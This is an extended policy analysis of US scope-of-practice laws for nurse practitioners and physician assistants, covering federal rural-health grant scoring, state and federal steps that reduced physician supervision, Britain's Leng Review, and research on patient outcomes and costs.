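In 2025 Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs it, decided to reward states for looser scope-of-practice laws. Under CMS's notice inviting applications, *Rural Health Transformation Program* (2025), half of each year's $10 billion goes to the states in equal shares. CMS divides the other $5 billion by points, and half of the points depend on facts about the state, such as the size of its rural population.

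Scope of practice accounts for 1.75% of the points. A state's score is the average of its scores for PAs, NPs, pharmacists and dental hygienists. For NPs, a state gets 0 for restricted practice, 50 for reduced practice and 100 for full practice. CMS takes the NP ratings from AANP's map and uses AAPA's scale for PAs, so two associations that campaign for looser rules decide how to classify each state. AAPA (2025) welcomed the decision, and AANP's *RHTP State Resource Sheet* is a guide to checking and raising a state's NP score.

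The amount at stake is smaller than the publicity implies. Scope of practice determines the allocation of about $87.5 million a year among all fifty states. The *Rural Health Transformation (RHT) Program Scoring Calculation Fact Sheet* works through a factor of the same weight, assuming that the states' scores add up to 2,500. On that assumption, a state that moved its NPs from restricted to full practice would add 25 points to its scope score, or a hundredth of the total, and gain about $875,000 a year. The average award for 2026 was about $200 million. (A separate factor gives some credit for plans to widen the roles of "mid-level practitioners", so the full reward may be somewhat larger.)

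States could also earn points by promising to change their laws. A state that did so received half credit at once and would receive full credit when the law passed. If it fails to act by the end of 2027, CMS will cancel the points and recover the money they brought in, and the state cannot challenge that in court.

Only New Jersey and Tennessee promised full practice authority for NPs, according to Livanos (2026) in *APRN Legislative Updates*, a briefing for nursing regulators. In CMS's *Rural Health Transformation 50 State Spotlights*, Delaware promises to widen the scope of practice for several professions and Arkansas promises to widen it for pharmacists, while Georgia promises nothing on scope of practice. By comparison, six states offered to revisit their laws on building new hospitals, according to CBS News' *Trump dangles rural health dollars to push states to change hospital laws*.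 Those laws have their own 1.75% factor, so a state can gain up to four times as much by changing them as by freeing its NPs from supervision.

New Jersey changed its law in 2026, though it had a more urgent reason than the grant. In 2020, because of the pandemic, the state had waived its requirement that NPs have an agreement with a physician, and the waiver was still in force at the start of 2026. The outgoing governor ended the state of emergency, which gave NPs thirty days to find a physician. The new governor, Mikie Sherrill, extended the waiver, but it expired on 2 April and the requirement returned after nearly six years. Sherrill also signed a law that lets some advanced practice nurses work without an agreement. Its supporters had asked for independence after 2,400 hours or 24 months, but the law requires 5,000 hours and covers only primary and behavioural health care, so it isn't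 clear that New Jersey has kept its promise of full practice.

Utah also loosened its law in 2026, for PAs. It cut the time they must work under an agreement before practising independently from 10,000 hours to 8,500, according to Copic's *Legislative Landscape* (2026), a malpractice insurer's summary. The change came from the state's own periodic review of licensing, so the federal fund probably had little to do with it. The same review had recommended a new requirement that NPs work 6,000 hours as registered nurses before getting a licence. Legislators reduced the requirement to 2,000 hours and then removed it.

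The fund's larger effect may be on debates in states that made no policy commitments to CMS. Livanos describes supporters of NPs telling legislators that a restrictive bill could put the state's rural money at risk. Under CMS's rules only a small part of the money depends on NP law, but legislators who hear "$50 billion" may not realise this. Florida had made no policy commitments, yet a bill there modelled on the programme proposed letting advanced practice nurses work independently outside primary care.

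### Organised medicine

The American Medical Association calls the widening of other professions' powers "scope creep" and has made stopping it one of its main causes. Since 2006 it has run a coalition of medical societies that pays for campaigns in the states. Its main argument, which Robeznieks makes in *Why stopping scope creep is about protecting patients*, an article for the association, is that physicians have far longer clinical training. Most patients with a cough or a sore leg have nothing serious. A clinician who has seen many more patients is more likely to recognise the one who does, and an unsupervised NP has nobody to notice a mistake.

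The article describes the case of Alexus Ochoa-Dockins, a 19-year-old college athlete who died about 12 hours after a family NP in charge of her care in an Oklahoma emergency department missed a blood clot in her lungs. A jury awarded her estate $6.19 million. A case like this carries weight in a committee hearing, where it is harder to point to the people who benefit from easier access to a clinic.

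But Oklahoma already required physicians to supervise NPs' prescribing when Ochoa-Dockins died, and the rule did not put a physician in the emergency department that night. The case is a strong argument for having one there, but a weaker one for keeping agreements that a physician can satisfy from another town. Similarly, the training hours support only review that physicians actually carry out, and they don't show how much training a particular task requires. Somebody may need 10,000 hours to run an emergency department and far fewer to manage high blood pressure.

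Nursing research lends some support to the physicians' position. Robeznieks quotes a study in the *Journal of Nursing Regulation* by researchers at Johns Hopkins and elsewhere. It found that few NPs held emergency certification and that the qualifications expected of them varied widely. The researchers concluded that, until this changed, NPs should not work unsupervised in emergency departments, even where state law allowed it.

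Medical societies also promote their own bills. Some would stop nurses with doctorates from calling themselves "doctor", and others would move the regulation of advanced practice nurses to a medical board. Livanos calls such bills "retaliatory" because they tend to appear where NPs are seeking independence, although their sponsors would say they protect patients. A 2026 Missouri bill would have required a physician to remain actively involved in every patient's care. It had not received a hearing by the spring, while a bill to end collaborative agreements had cleared a committee chaired by the senator who introduced it.

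Texas is the clearest example of a large state that has kept supervision. An NP there still needs a physician to delegate the power to prescribe. Legislators have relaxed the terms, and in 2013 they raised from four to seven the number of NPs and PAs to whom one physician could delegate, but they have repeatedly declined to end the requirement. Texas has more rural residents than any other state, so a shortage of rural doctors can't be enough on its own to make a state end supervision. The Texas Medical Association has its own political action committee and opposes NP independence at each session, as one would expect from McMichael's results. The legislature meets in regular session only every other year, so supporters of a failed bill usually have to wait two years to try again.

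The federal fund has not put much pressure on Texas either. The state received $281.3 million for 2026, the largest award in the country, according to *The $50B rural health fund’s practice modernization push* in Becker's Hospital Review. Montana, which allows NPs full practice, received $233.5 million. On the earlier assumption, Texas's NP law cost the state about 0.3% of its award.

### Britain's Leng Review

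Britain has recently tightened the limits on a similar profession. Its physician associates, modelled on American physician assistants, work under a doctor's supervision and cannot prescribe. In 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) in England planned to increase their number from about 3,250 to 10,000 by 2036–37, partly to relieve a shortage of doctors. Some in general practice were already seeing patients who had not yet been seen by a doctor.

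The death of Emily Chesterton, a 30-year-old actor, in November 2022 did the most to turn opinion. She had gone twice to a London GP surgery with symptoms of a blood clot, and both times saw a physician associate, who missed it. She believed she had seen a doctor. The coroner found that she would probably have survived if the surgery had sent her to hospital. Other deaths followed, and her parents campaigned for tighter rules. The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, called for a halt to recruitment in late 2023. Its members had an interest of their own, since many more doctors were applying for specialist training than there were places, but the deaths gave their objections more force than a dispute over jobs would have had.

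In November 2024 the health secretary, Wes Streeting, asked Gillian Leng, a doctor who had led the body that writes the NHS's clinical guidelines, to review the profession. Leng reported in July 2025 that the research was too limited to show whether physician associates were safe or unsafe in general, and recommended keeping the role but changing it. She advised that they should not see undiagnosed patients, except under national protocols for minor conditions. New ones should spend two years in hospitals before working in general practice, and each should have a named doctor as supervisor. She also recommended changing the title to "physician assistant" so that patients would not mistake them for doctors. The government accepted all her recommendations.

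A few well-publicised deaths, and an organised profession ready to campaign on them, were enough to reverse the direction of policy even though nobody had a good measure of the overall risk. The reversal was probably easier in Britain than it would be in the United States. Physician associates in Britain had never won legal independence, there were only a few thousand of them, and nearly all worked in one national health service. An American state that wanted to restore supervision of NPs would have to take independence away from people whose clinics depend on it, and find physicians willing to supervise them.

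## The legal steps by which supervision was reduced

Some legislatures have ended physician supervision of nurse practitioners by repealing the law that required it. Elsewhere, courts, agencies, governors and legislatures kept a supervision rule in force but changed whom it covered, what satisfied it or where it applied. Most of these changes would not appear in a list of repealed statutes.

### A court's reading of a new statute

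Missouri's nursing law once defined professional nursing as work done "under the supervision and direction of" a medical practitioner. In 1975 the legislature adopted a new definition without that phrase. The new definition introduced its examples of nursing, which included "nursing diagnosis", with the words "including, but not limited to". It was unclear how much more a nurse could now do. The Missouri Attorney General's *Opinion No. 32-80* (1980) concluded that registered nurses could not diagnose and treat illness under a physician's general, rather than direct, supervision, and so could not do everything an NP was expected to do under the federal rural-clinics law. The office tacitly reversed itself later that year, but the state's medical board kept objecting to such work.

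The dispute reached court over a family-planning agency in south-eastern Missouri that served about 3,500 people a year, mostly on low incomes. According to the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Sermchief v. Gonzales* (1983), two of its nurses took histories, performed breast and pelvic examinations and provided contraceptive pills and intrauterine devices. They followed written standing orders that the agency's physicians had signed for each nurse by name. If a nurse found a condition that the orders listed as a reason for caution, she referred the patient to a physician. Nobody alleged that either nurse had harmed anyone, but the board threatened to proceed against the nurses for practising medicine without a licence and against the physicians for helping them. The two nurses and five physicians sued.

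The trial judge sided with the board, finding among other things that only a medical graduate could interpret a pelvic examination. The supreme court reversed the decision on 22 November 1983. Courts presume that a legislature that amends a statute means to change the law. The legislature had removed the supervision requirement and added an open-ended list of nursing functions, which the judges took as a sign that it wanted nurses to be able to take on new ones. The court also reasoned that standing orders were so common by 1975 that the legislature must have known about them, yet it had not forbidden them. The court held that a nurse who looked for symptoms a physician had described, in order to give a treatment the physician had prescribed, was making a nursing diagnosis. It declined both sides' request to define where nursing ends and medicine begins, because it expected an "avalanche"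 of malpractice suits over the line.

*Court Upholds Expanded Practice Roles for Nurses*, a 1984 commentary, describes the decision as the first reported judicial interpretation of a modern nursing practice act. The decision let the nurses work without a physician close by, but they still depended on a physician's instructions. In *Supervising RNs and Advance Nurse Practitioners*, a guide for Missouri physicians, Rathbun and Richards (1997) interpreted the decision to mean that the nurse's authority to treat came from the physician's licence. A patient who did not fit a protocol had to go to the physician, and Rathbun and Richards estimated that a nurse in family practice would need 50 to 100 protocols.

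The court's ruling on what the 1975 statute allowed could not stop the legislature from adding conditions later, and Missouri went on to write much more detailed rules. A 1993 law required three state boards to regulate written collaboration, and after three years of negotiation their rules took effect on 30 September 1996. An advanced practice nurse had to work beside the physician for a month before moving to another site, which could be no more than 30 miles away by road (50 in a shortage area). The physician had to review the nurse's work every two weeks and see any patient with a new or significantly changed condition within two weeks. One physician could supervise at most three full-time advanced practice nurses, and none of the nurses could prescribe controlled drugs. Missouri has since relaxed that prohibition, but it was not among the full-practice states on Cortigiano's list in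 July 2026.

### From "supervision" to "collaboration"

Physician assistants (PAs) have mostly gained independence through changes in wording. In May 2017 their national association adopted a policy called Optimal Team Practice, asking states to stop requiring each PA to have a legal relationship with a particular physician, to let PAs sit on the boards that regulate them, and to let insurers pay PAs directly. The association still described PAs as members of teams that included physicians. It objected to the legal requirement for a named supervisor, which it thought made PAs harder to employ than NPs.

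Illinois made the mildest kind of change that year. Its new PA law replaced "supervising physician" with "collaborating physician" but still required a written agreement, so a PA could have noticed no difference at work. This fits McMichael and Markowitz's view that "supervising" and "collaborating" differ little in law.

North Dakota's 2019 law went further and dropped the written agreement for PAs in hospitals, clinics with their own system for checking credentials, and physician-owned practices. It instead required PAs to collaborate with, consult or refer to the appropriate member of the health care team, depending on the patient's condition, the PA's competence and the standard of care. The practice decided how much collaboration that involved, and the PA was legally responsible for the care. PAs who owned a practice needed the medical board's approval, and those with fewer than 4,000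 hours of experience still needed an agreement with a physician.

Both states' laws use the word "collaborate." In Illinois it describes a relationship with a named doctor, which an inspector can check. In North Dakota it describes something close to what any careful clinician does, so a PA could comply without consulting anyone on a day when no case called for it. The decision about oversight also moved from the state to the employer, which may well choose closer supervision than the old law required, or much less if physicians' time is expensive.

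Wyoming removed its supervision requirement for physician assistants (PAs) in 2021, and in 2023 Montana and Arizona let PAs with 8,000 hours of experience work without an agreement. These states are still exceptions. *Scope of Practice Laws Affecting Team‐Based Heart Disease Care in Rural America*, a study of 13 jurisdictions, found that a PA's scope of practice depended on a collaborative agreement in 12 of them.

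### Release after a transition period

Many states have kept a supervision rule for new NPs and dropped it for experienced ones. New York did this in two steps. A 2014 law, in effect from January 2015, excused NPs with more than 3,600 hours of practice from having a written agreement with a physician. They still had to maintain a collaborative relationship with a physician or a hospital and record it on a form. The legislature had set the law to expire in 2021 and had to vote again to keep it. In April 2022 it removed the collaboration requirement for these experienced NPs. Less experienced NPs still need the written agreement.

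California's route is longer. Assembly Bill 890, signed in September 2020, requires an NP to practise full-time for three years, or for 4,600 hours, under a physician's written procedures. The NP may then work without them, but only in a group setting where at least one physician also practises. After three more years there, the NP can apply to work independently anywhere. The state certified its first NPs for group settings in early 2023, so none could qualify for full independence until 2026.

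Wisconsin is the latest state to reduce supervision. Its governor, Tony Evers, vetoed two earlier bills, in 2022 and 2024. According to *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026), he signed a version with a longer supervised period, limits on pain treatment and restrictions on professional titles after the state medical society dropped its opposition. The law, *2025 Wisconsin Act 17* (Wisconsin Legislature, 2025), was enacted on 8 August 2025 and took effect on 1 September 2026. Much of its text corrects other laws that mention advanced practice nurses, including one on who may certify that a child is too ill for school.

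According to a legislative memo in the Wisconsin Department of Safety and Professional Services' *Board of Nursing Rules Committee* (2026) papers, a nurse needs 3,840 hours of professional nursing in a clinical setting and another 3,840 in the advanced role, each over at least 24 months. That is 7,680 hours in all, although many NPs will have completed the first half before they qualified. During the second half, a physician or dentist must be immediately available for consultation and accept responsibility for the nurse's actions, but the conditions don't include reading charts.

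Even then, the nurse must document the hours and obtain the nursing board's approval before practising independently, and an employer may still insist on a collaborative agreement. Nurses who treat chronic pain with invasive techniques must generally work with a pain specialist unless they practise in a hospital or hold hospital privileges. Nurse-midwives are exempt from the collaboration requirement from the start, though they must file a plan for births outside hospital.

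*38th Annual APRN Legislative Update* (Phillips, 2026) lists 21 states that already had some kind of transition period before Wisconsin's law took effect. Colorado's was the shortest, at 750 hours, and Arkansas and Oklahoma had the longest in hours, at 6,240. In Oklahoma, completing those hours only lets an NP apply to prescribe independently. Bargaining between medical and nursing groups, as in Wisconsin, explains the range better than any difference in NPs' training.

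States can also shorten transition periods after adopting them. The California Health Care Foundation's *Expanding the Role of Nurse Practitioners in California* (2019) reported that Virginia required five years and 9,000 hours, Delaware two years and 4,000 hours, and Colorado 1,000 hours. By January 2026, Virginia had cut its period to three years, or 5,400 hours, and Colorado had cut its period to 750 hours. Delaware was no longer on Phillips's list.

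These periods also vary in how closely anyone watches the NP. Of the 14 states with transition periods in the foundation's 2019 survey, seven let an experienced NP oversee the new one. In Vermont, the NP alone signed the form confirming that the hours were complete, while in Maryland the requirement ended after 18 months with no further paperwork. Delaware, unusually, had the physician complete a form on the NP's competence as well as experience. Most of these laws therefore set only a length of experience, on the assumption that an unsafe NP would have been found out by then, which depends on someone having checked the NP's work.

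A transition period has all the drawbacks of the old rule for a new NP. Phillips's respondents in nine states reported significant barriers to completing one, such as physicians' fees and a lack of physicians in rural areas. An NP who wants to work in a county with no doctor may have to work elsewhere for the first few years.

### Governors and nurse anaesthetists

Nurse anaesthetists are advanced practice nurses who give anaesthesia. Medicare has long required participating hospitals to have them supervised by either the practitioner performing the operation or an anaesthesiologist who is immediately available. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the agency that ran Medicare issued a rule that would have removed this requirement and left supervision to state law. The Bush administration suspended the rule before it took effect. Its replacement, published on 13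 November 2001, kept the federal requirement but let each state opt out.

A governor can opt a state out of the supervision requirement by submitting a letter. The governor must first consult the state's boards of medicine and nursing about access to anaesthesia and its quality, and then attest that opting out is in the interests of the state's citizens and consistent with its law. The governor doesn't need the boards' agreement or a vote of the legislature. The exemption takes effect when the letter is submitted, and a governor can withdraw it just as easily.

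Iowa was the first state to opt out, in December 2001. By 2012 seventeen states had done so, and several more have followed since 2020. Colorado's governor limited the exemption to certain rural hospitals. A new governor of Montana withdrew the state's opt-out in May 2005 and restored it the next month. Physicians' groups sued in California and Colorado, arguing that the opt-outs conflicted with state law, but lost both cases.

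The federal regulation still requires physician supervision of nurse anaesthetists, more than twenty years after governors began exempting their states from it. Anyone who read only the main rule would wrongly assume that it binds a hospital in Iowa, which is exempt. Letting governors grant exemptions also moved a contested decision from Washington, where the anaesthesiologists had just won, to dozens of states, where they would have to persuade each governor separately.

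### What counts as being present

Federal agencies have also loosened supervision by relaxing rules on when a physician must be present. The 1977 law on rural clinics called for physician oversight, and later regulations required a physician to be at the clinic at least once every two weeks, except in extraordinary circumstances. CMS deleted that requirement in a rule published on 12 May 2014, which took effect that July. It made the same change for small rural hospitals and federally supported health centres.

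The physician still had to provide medical direction, supervise the staff and review patients' records periodically, all of which a doctor can do by telephone and computer. Working this way might spare the physician a day of driving to a remote clinic for an unnecessary visit. But a physician who reads the records from a distance learns only what the staff wrote down, while a visiting physician could also see a patient the NP was unsure about or hear something from the receptionist.

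The change to "direct supervision" under Medicare was larger. Medicare pays for some services only if a physician or other qualified practitioner directly supervises the person providing them. Before the pandemic, the supervisor had to be in the same office suite and immediately available, though not necessarily in the room. In March 2020 CMS let supervisors meet this condition by live video for the duration of the pandemic. It extended the permission several times and made it permanent from 1 January 2026 for most of these services. The connection must have both sound and picture, and the permission doesn't cover surgical procedures for which Medicare's payment includes 10 or 90 days of follow-up care.

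CMS has explained that the supervisor must be able to join by video immediately but doesn't have to watch. The rule also applies to "incident to" billing, so a physician at home with a laptop can supervise an NP's visit with an established patient at a clinic across town, and the practice can bill as if the physician had provided the care. Medicare still requires "direct supervision" of those visits, but its definition now includes this arrangement, which would have broken the rule in 2019.

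### Veterans' hospitals

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs the country's largest integrated health system, with hospitals in nearly every state. On 14 December 2016 it published a rule giving NPs, nurse-midwives and clinical nurse specialists full practice authority in their VA work. The rule took effect in January 2017 and overrides conflicting state laws, as valid federal regulations do. An NP could then treat veterans at a VA clinic in Texas without a delegating physician, but would still need one to treat the same patients at a private clinic there. State limits on prescribing controlled drugs continued to apply.

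The VA's proposed rule had included nurse anaesthetists. It drew more than 200,000 public comments, many about anaesthesia, and the department left nurse anaesthetists out of the final rule, saying it had no general shortage of anaesthesia services. Physicians' groups had failed to keep state supervision laws in force across the VA, but they kept supervision in the one specialty where they campaigned hardest.

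### Waivers in the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, governors and federal officials suspended many supervision rules within a few weeks because they expected hospitals to run short of staff. The orders were temporary, and what happened to them later varied.

CMS waived its supervision requirement for nurse anaesthetists nationally until the federal public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023. The requirement then applied again in states that had not opted out of it. New Jersey's waiver for nurse practitioners lapsed in April 2026.

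Other suspensions led to lasting changes. New York suspended its collaboration requirement by executive order in March 2020 and two years later removed it by statute for experienced NPs. Massachusetts excused experienced advanced practice nurses from supervision during the emergency, and on 1 January 2021 the governor signed a law giving NPs independence after two years of supervised practice. Live video supervision also began as an emergency measure.

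Some of this change began before the pandemic. New York's NPs had been partly independent since 2015, and bills to give NPs in Massachusetts independence had been before the legislature for years. But after a waiver, supporters no longer have to persuade legislators to take an untried risk, because opponents have to explain why clinicians who have worked independently for two years should now need a physician. Supporters can still fail, as they did in New Jersey.

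### How many states have full practice

The number of full-practice states has risen steadily, though counts depend on how each author defines independence. Fitzgerald Health Education Associates (2015) dates the first full-practice laws to the 1980s, in Alaska, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Medicine without doctors?* counts five such states in 1994.

*Trumping Professional Roles* (2001) found that 21 states and Washington, D.C. let NPs practise to some degree without a physician in 2000, but only 12 states and D.C. let them prescribe independently. The first list includes Texas, where NPs needed a physician to prescribe anything, and the second includes Wisconsin, which the same authors classed as requiring physician supervision. Ten states and D.C. are on both lists, and that is probably the best figure to compare with later ones.

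*Titling the NP* (Bishop, 2014) gives 19 states and D.C. for November 2014. Fitzgerald Health Education Associates counted 21 and D.C. in May 2015, and *Barriers to Practice and the Impact on Health Care* reported 22 and D.C. in 2017. AANP counted 27 and D.C. in July 2026.

Two counts from 2019 are higher than AANP's current one because they used broader criteria, not because a wave of states later restored supervision. The California Health Care Foundation counted 28 states and D.C., including Illinois, Kentucky, Virginia and West Virginia, which AANP leaves out. *Mapping Nurse Practitioners' Scope of Practice Laws* found that 30 of 51 jurisdictions allowed independent practice, but three of them allowed it only for NPs who were not prescribing, or not prescribing certain drugs.

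Wisconsin's new law may bring AANP's count of full-practice states to 28. AANP's *State Policy Fact Sheet* (2025) classed Wisconsin as reduced practice but noted that the law would take effect in September 2026, and the state was still in that category in July 2026. The Wisconsin Nurses Association had already called it the 29th full-practice state when the governor signed the bill, which makes sense if the association counted D.C. as a state. The law's transition period need not keep AANP from counting Wisconsin, since it counts New York, which also has one, but the law's limits on pain treatment might. A route to independence may not be enough, since AANP still listed California as restricted in July 2026, the year that state's first NPs could complete its route.

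### Repeal and gradual reduction

Outright repeal is common if one looks only at states' current laws. Of the 27 full-practice states in July 2026, 16 were not on Phillips's list of states with transition periods, so NPs there can generally practise without a physician from the day they are licensed. The other 11 still require new NPs to work under some form of oversight.

Fourteen of those 16 states were already on the California Health Care Foundation's list of states that granted full practice at licensing, though Utah, one of the fourteen, attached a temporary condition in 2019 to prescribing the most tightly controlled drugs. Since 2019, only Delaware and Kansas have joined them, and Delaware had a transition period first. Massachusetts, New York and Wisconsin have instead exempted experienced NPs from the supervision rule but kept it for new ones. The states most willing to repeal supervision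 outright had mostly done so by 2019, and later states have had to bargain with stronger medical societies.

Outright repeal was even rarer in federal rules. CMS stopped requiring physicians to visit rural clinics every two weeks, but still required them to supervise the clinics. Its regulations still require supervision of nurse anaesthetists, though governors can opt their states out. CMS also kept the term "direct supervision" but changed its definition. The VA's rule left state laws in force outside the VA.

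Most changes in any one year are smaller still. By Phillips's count, 23 states changed their laws or rules on advanced practice nurses in 2025. Georgia let NPs and PAs prescribe a five-day emergency supply of two opioids to adults. New Mexico stopped requiring NPs to submit a list of the drugs they would prescribe, and Ohio widened the range of documents they could sign. None of these changes would attract much attention, and a physician might reasonably support all three. Over twenty years, though, changes of this size can leave a supervising physician with so little to do that repealing the supervision requirement looks like a formality.

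## What happened to patients and costs

To find out whether legally required physician supervision improves the care nurse practitioners (NPs) give, researchers have to compare NPs who are under such a rule with NPs who aren't. Campaigners on both sides nevertheless rely heavily on comparisons between NPs and physicians. Those comparisons can show how much a good supervisor might have to correct, but not whether a supervision rule corrects any of it. An NP might be worse than a physician at diagnosing chest pain and gain nothing from a supervisor who reads the chart a month later, or might do as well as a physician because a physician is checking the work.

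### Nurse practitioners and physicians in primary care

Mundinger and colleagues (2000) ran the best-known trial, reported in *Primary Care Outcomes in Patients Treated by Nurse Practitioners or Physicians*. They randomly assigned 1,316 people in New York City to NPs or physicians. The patients had no regular source of care and had recently been to an emergency department or urgent care centre. The two groups reported similar health after six months and had used about the same amount of care after a year. Among patients with high blood pressure, the diastolic (lower) reading was slightly better under NPs, averaging 82 compared with 85 under physicians.

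The NPs could prescribe, refer and admit patients on the same terms as the physicians, which makes the comparison unusually fair. But the trial had only seven NPs, and the harm from a missed cancer or badly managed diabetes can take years to appear. New York still required NPs to have an agreement with a physician, so the trial can't show how they would have performed without one.

Laurant and colleagues (2018) pooled 18 randomised trials from several countries in *Nurses as Substitutes for Doctors in Primary Care*, a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. Not all the nurses in the trials were NPs. The review concluded that care led by nurses probably produces similar or better health for a broad range of conditions, and that patients are probably slightly more satisfied with it. Nurses' consultations were longer, and the effect on cost was uncertain. The economists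 Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, are sceptical of the older trials in this literature. They quote a warning in the review's 2005 edition that only one study was large enough to test whether the care was equivalent. A small trial may find no difference because it had too few patients to detect one.

Studies of the Veterans Affairs (VA) health system are much larger. Liu and colleagues (2020) followed about 800,000 patients whom the VA reassigned to another physician or to an NP after their primary care physician left. Costs and clinical results were similar for the two groups, and the NPs' patients went into hospital slightly less often. Chan and Chen object that the VA may have sent different kinds of patients to each profession. They make an exception for Currie and Zhang (2025), who found that NPs and physician assistants (PAs), taken together, may do no worse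 than physicians in VA primary care. But the data for that study end in February 2017, only weeks after the VA freed its NPs from supervision, so most of the care it covers took place under a physician's oversight.

Physicians' groups object that much of the favourable research covers earlier cohorts of NPs, who, according to the I.M. Matters column, may have had more rigorous training and direct supervision. If so, the results may not hold for recent graduates who work alone. The column doesn't measure how training has changed, but it is right that a good record under supervision doesn't show whether supervision is needed.

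### Veterans' emergency departments

Chan and Chen (latest version December 2025) studied NPs who no longer had a legal supervisor. Their data cover 1.1 million daytime visits to 44 VA emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020, involving 1,348 physicians and 156 NPs.

The departments gave NPs younger and healthier patients than they gave physicians, so a simple comparison would have favoured the NPs. NPs' patients stayed 120 minutes on average, against 175 for physicians' patients, and cost $813 instead of $978. To account for the difference in patients, Chan and Chen used the staff rota, which affected whether a patient saw an NP but had nothing to do with how ill the patient was.

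Emergency departments set their rotas months ahead. A department may have two NPs on duty one Tuesday in March and none the next. The rota doesn't affect when people fall ill, so patients on the two days should be similar, but those who come on the first Tuesday are more likely to see an NP. Suppose that an extra NP on duty raises the share of patients who see one by 20 percentage points, and that the average stay for all patients rises by 3.6 minutes. If the rota affects patients only through who treats them, the increase comes entirely from the 20% who saw an NP because an extra one was on duty, so seeing an NP lengthened their stays by an average of 18 minutes. Economists call this an instrumental variable design. Chan and Chen compared patients who came to the same department in the same year and month, on the same day of the week and at the same hour, and checked that patients' age,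 illnesses and vital signs did not vary with the number of NPs on duty.

By this method, NPs lengthened a visit by 11%, or about 18 minutes, and raised its cost by 7%, or $66. They also raised the rate of preventable hospitalisations in the next 30 days by a quarter of a percentage point, or 20% of the average rate. Good earlier treatment can often avert these admissions. The estimate for deaths is too imprecise to show whether NPs raised or lowered them. About 1.2% of all patients died within 30 days, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of NPs runs from a decrease of 0.34 percentage points to an increase of 0.11 points.

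NPs requested more scans and specialist consultations than physicians did, so many seem to have sought help when unsure. The cost gap between NPs and physicians grew with the difficulty of the case, from 7% among patients of fairly low complexity to 25% among those with the most dangerous conditions. Even after allowing for NPs' lower pay, Chan and Chen estimate that assigning NPs a quarter of emergency patients of average complexity costs the VA $129 million a year more than having physicians treat everyone. If NPs took the simplest quarter instead, the extra cost would be about a fifth of that.

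The two professions also overlap considerably in productivity. If an NP and a physician were picked at random, the NP would be more productive up to 38% of the time. No state requires mediocre physicians to sign an agreement with good ones, even though the difference between a good and a mediocre physician was larger than the difference between the average physician and the average NP.

The study is good evidence that the average NP did worse than the average physician in these departments. The American Medical Association has publicised it as evidence against unsupervised practice, but all the NPs were legally independent, so there are no supervised NPs in the study to compare them with. In its closest approximation to a test of supervision, NPs' patients did no better when more productive physicians were on duty. Having a skilled physician in the building was apparently not enough to improve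 the NPs' results, though a physician with a duty to review each case might have done more.

### The Hattiesburg Clinic

Physicians' groups also cite figures from the Hattiesburg Clinic, a large physician-owned practice in Mississippi. For about 15 years, the clinic had let NPs and PAs act as the main primary care clinician for their own lists of patients. In *Targeting Value-Based Care with Physician-Led Care Teams*, Batson and colleagues (2022), who worked at the clinic, compared Medicare's spending on those patients with its spending on physicians' patients. From 2017 to 2019, Medicare spent $43 a month more on each patient of an NP or PA. After adjustment for how ill patients were, the gap was $119 a month. The clinic projected that this would come to $28.5 million a year if NPs and PAs looked after all of its roughly 20,000 Medicare patients. Physicians also scored better on nine of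 ten quality measures. The clinic reorganised its care so that physicians were in charge of every patient.

The clinic had a financial reason to get this right, since Medicare rewarded it for keeping spending down. But it did not assign patients to clinicians at random, and adjusting for patients' health nearly tripled the gap. Such adjustments depend on the diagnoses that clinicians record. If NPs recorded fewer of a patient's conditions than physicians did, their patients would look healthier than they were, and the spending on those patients would look more excessive. The NPs and PAs in Hattiesburg also had supervising physicians, as Mississippi law required. Even if the figures are accurate, they show expensive care under supervision, which is a weak argument for keeping a supervision rule. They fit better with the clinic's own remedy, which was to have physicians see the patients themselves.

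### Visits, prices and health after states dropped supervision

Most research on the supervision rules themselves uses changes in state law as a natural experiment. Researchers measure how much an outcome changed in a state that dropped supervision and subtract the change over the same years in states that kept it. This difference-in-differences design removes the effects of anything that influenced all the states equally, such as a recession or a bad flu season. It fails if outcomes in the two groups of states would have diverged anyway.

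Traczynski and Udalova (2018), in *Nurse practitioner independence, health care utilization, and health outcomes*, applied this design to a national household survey. After NPs gained independence, people had routine check-ups more often and received better care. Patients with conditions that a clinic can usually manage, such as asthma, visited emergency departments less often. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* used a similar design and found that parents rated their children's health more highly after such reforms.

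Markowitz and Smith (2023), who favour looser rules, raise the main objection in *Nurse Practitioner Scope of Practice and Patient Harm*. Most of this research measures the health of everyone in a state and can't show who treated whom. Physicians who no longer do paperwork for an NP may see more patients, and new clinics may treat people who previously went without care. These benefits are real, but they could hide harm to some NPs' patients, because a state's average health can improve while a few people suffer from errors that a supervisor would have caught.

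More recent work using the same survey is less encouraging. *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes* (Ahn, 2025) studied reforms between 2010 and 2019 and grouped people by how many chronic conditions they had before the law changed. *Who Benefits When Nurse Practitioners Gain Independence?* (Ahn, 2026), a summary of the results, reports that the sickest group, with three or more conditions, increased their visits to NPs by 0.29 a year, or 46%, and slightly reduced their visits to primary care physicians. Healthier people's visits changed little. Diagnoses rose, including new diagnoses of high blood pressure, which rose by 3.4 percentage points among people with fewer existing conditions.

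None of this seems to have made people healthier. Physical health scores fell by about 0.6 points a year, too little to matter clinically, and the sickest patients visited emergency departments somewhat more often. Ahn suggests that NPs may have found unnoticed diseases, diagnosed too readily, or treated patients inadequately. People who have just learned of a heart condition may also report worse health, even if they are no sicker than before.

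The increase in visits by the sickest patients is still a reason for caution, because in the VA's emergency departments the gap between NPs and physicians was widest for complicated cases. The patients in Ahn's study were mostly seeking ordinary office care, where errors are less likely to be dangerous. But evidence that NPs are safe with the relatively healthy patients they used to see may not apply to the patients who come to them after a reform.

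The usual reference on prices is *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (2016), in which Kleiner and colleagues used insurance claims for well-child visits, routine examinations that differ little between clinics. Stricter limits on what NPs could do raised the price by 3% to 16%. They found no sign that looser rules affected infant mortality or malpractice premiums, and concluded that the restrictions raised costs without improving safety. The price result is more persuasive than the safety result. Most infant deaths result from prematurity, birth defects and other causes that a clinician at a check-up can do little about, so infant mortality would barely change even if NPs were missing problems. Check-ups are also among the simplest services NPs provide, and the saving may not extend to patients whose NPs order more scans.

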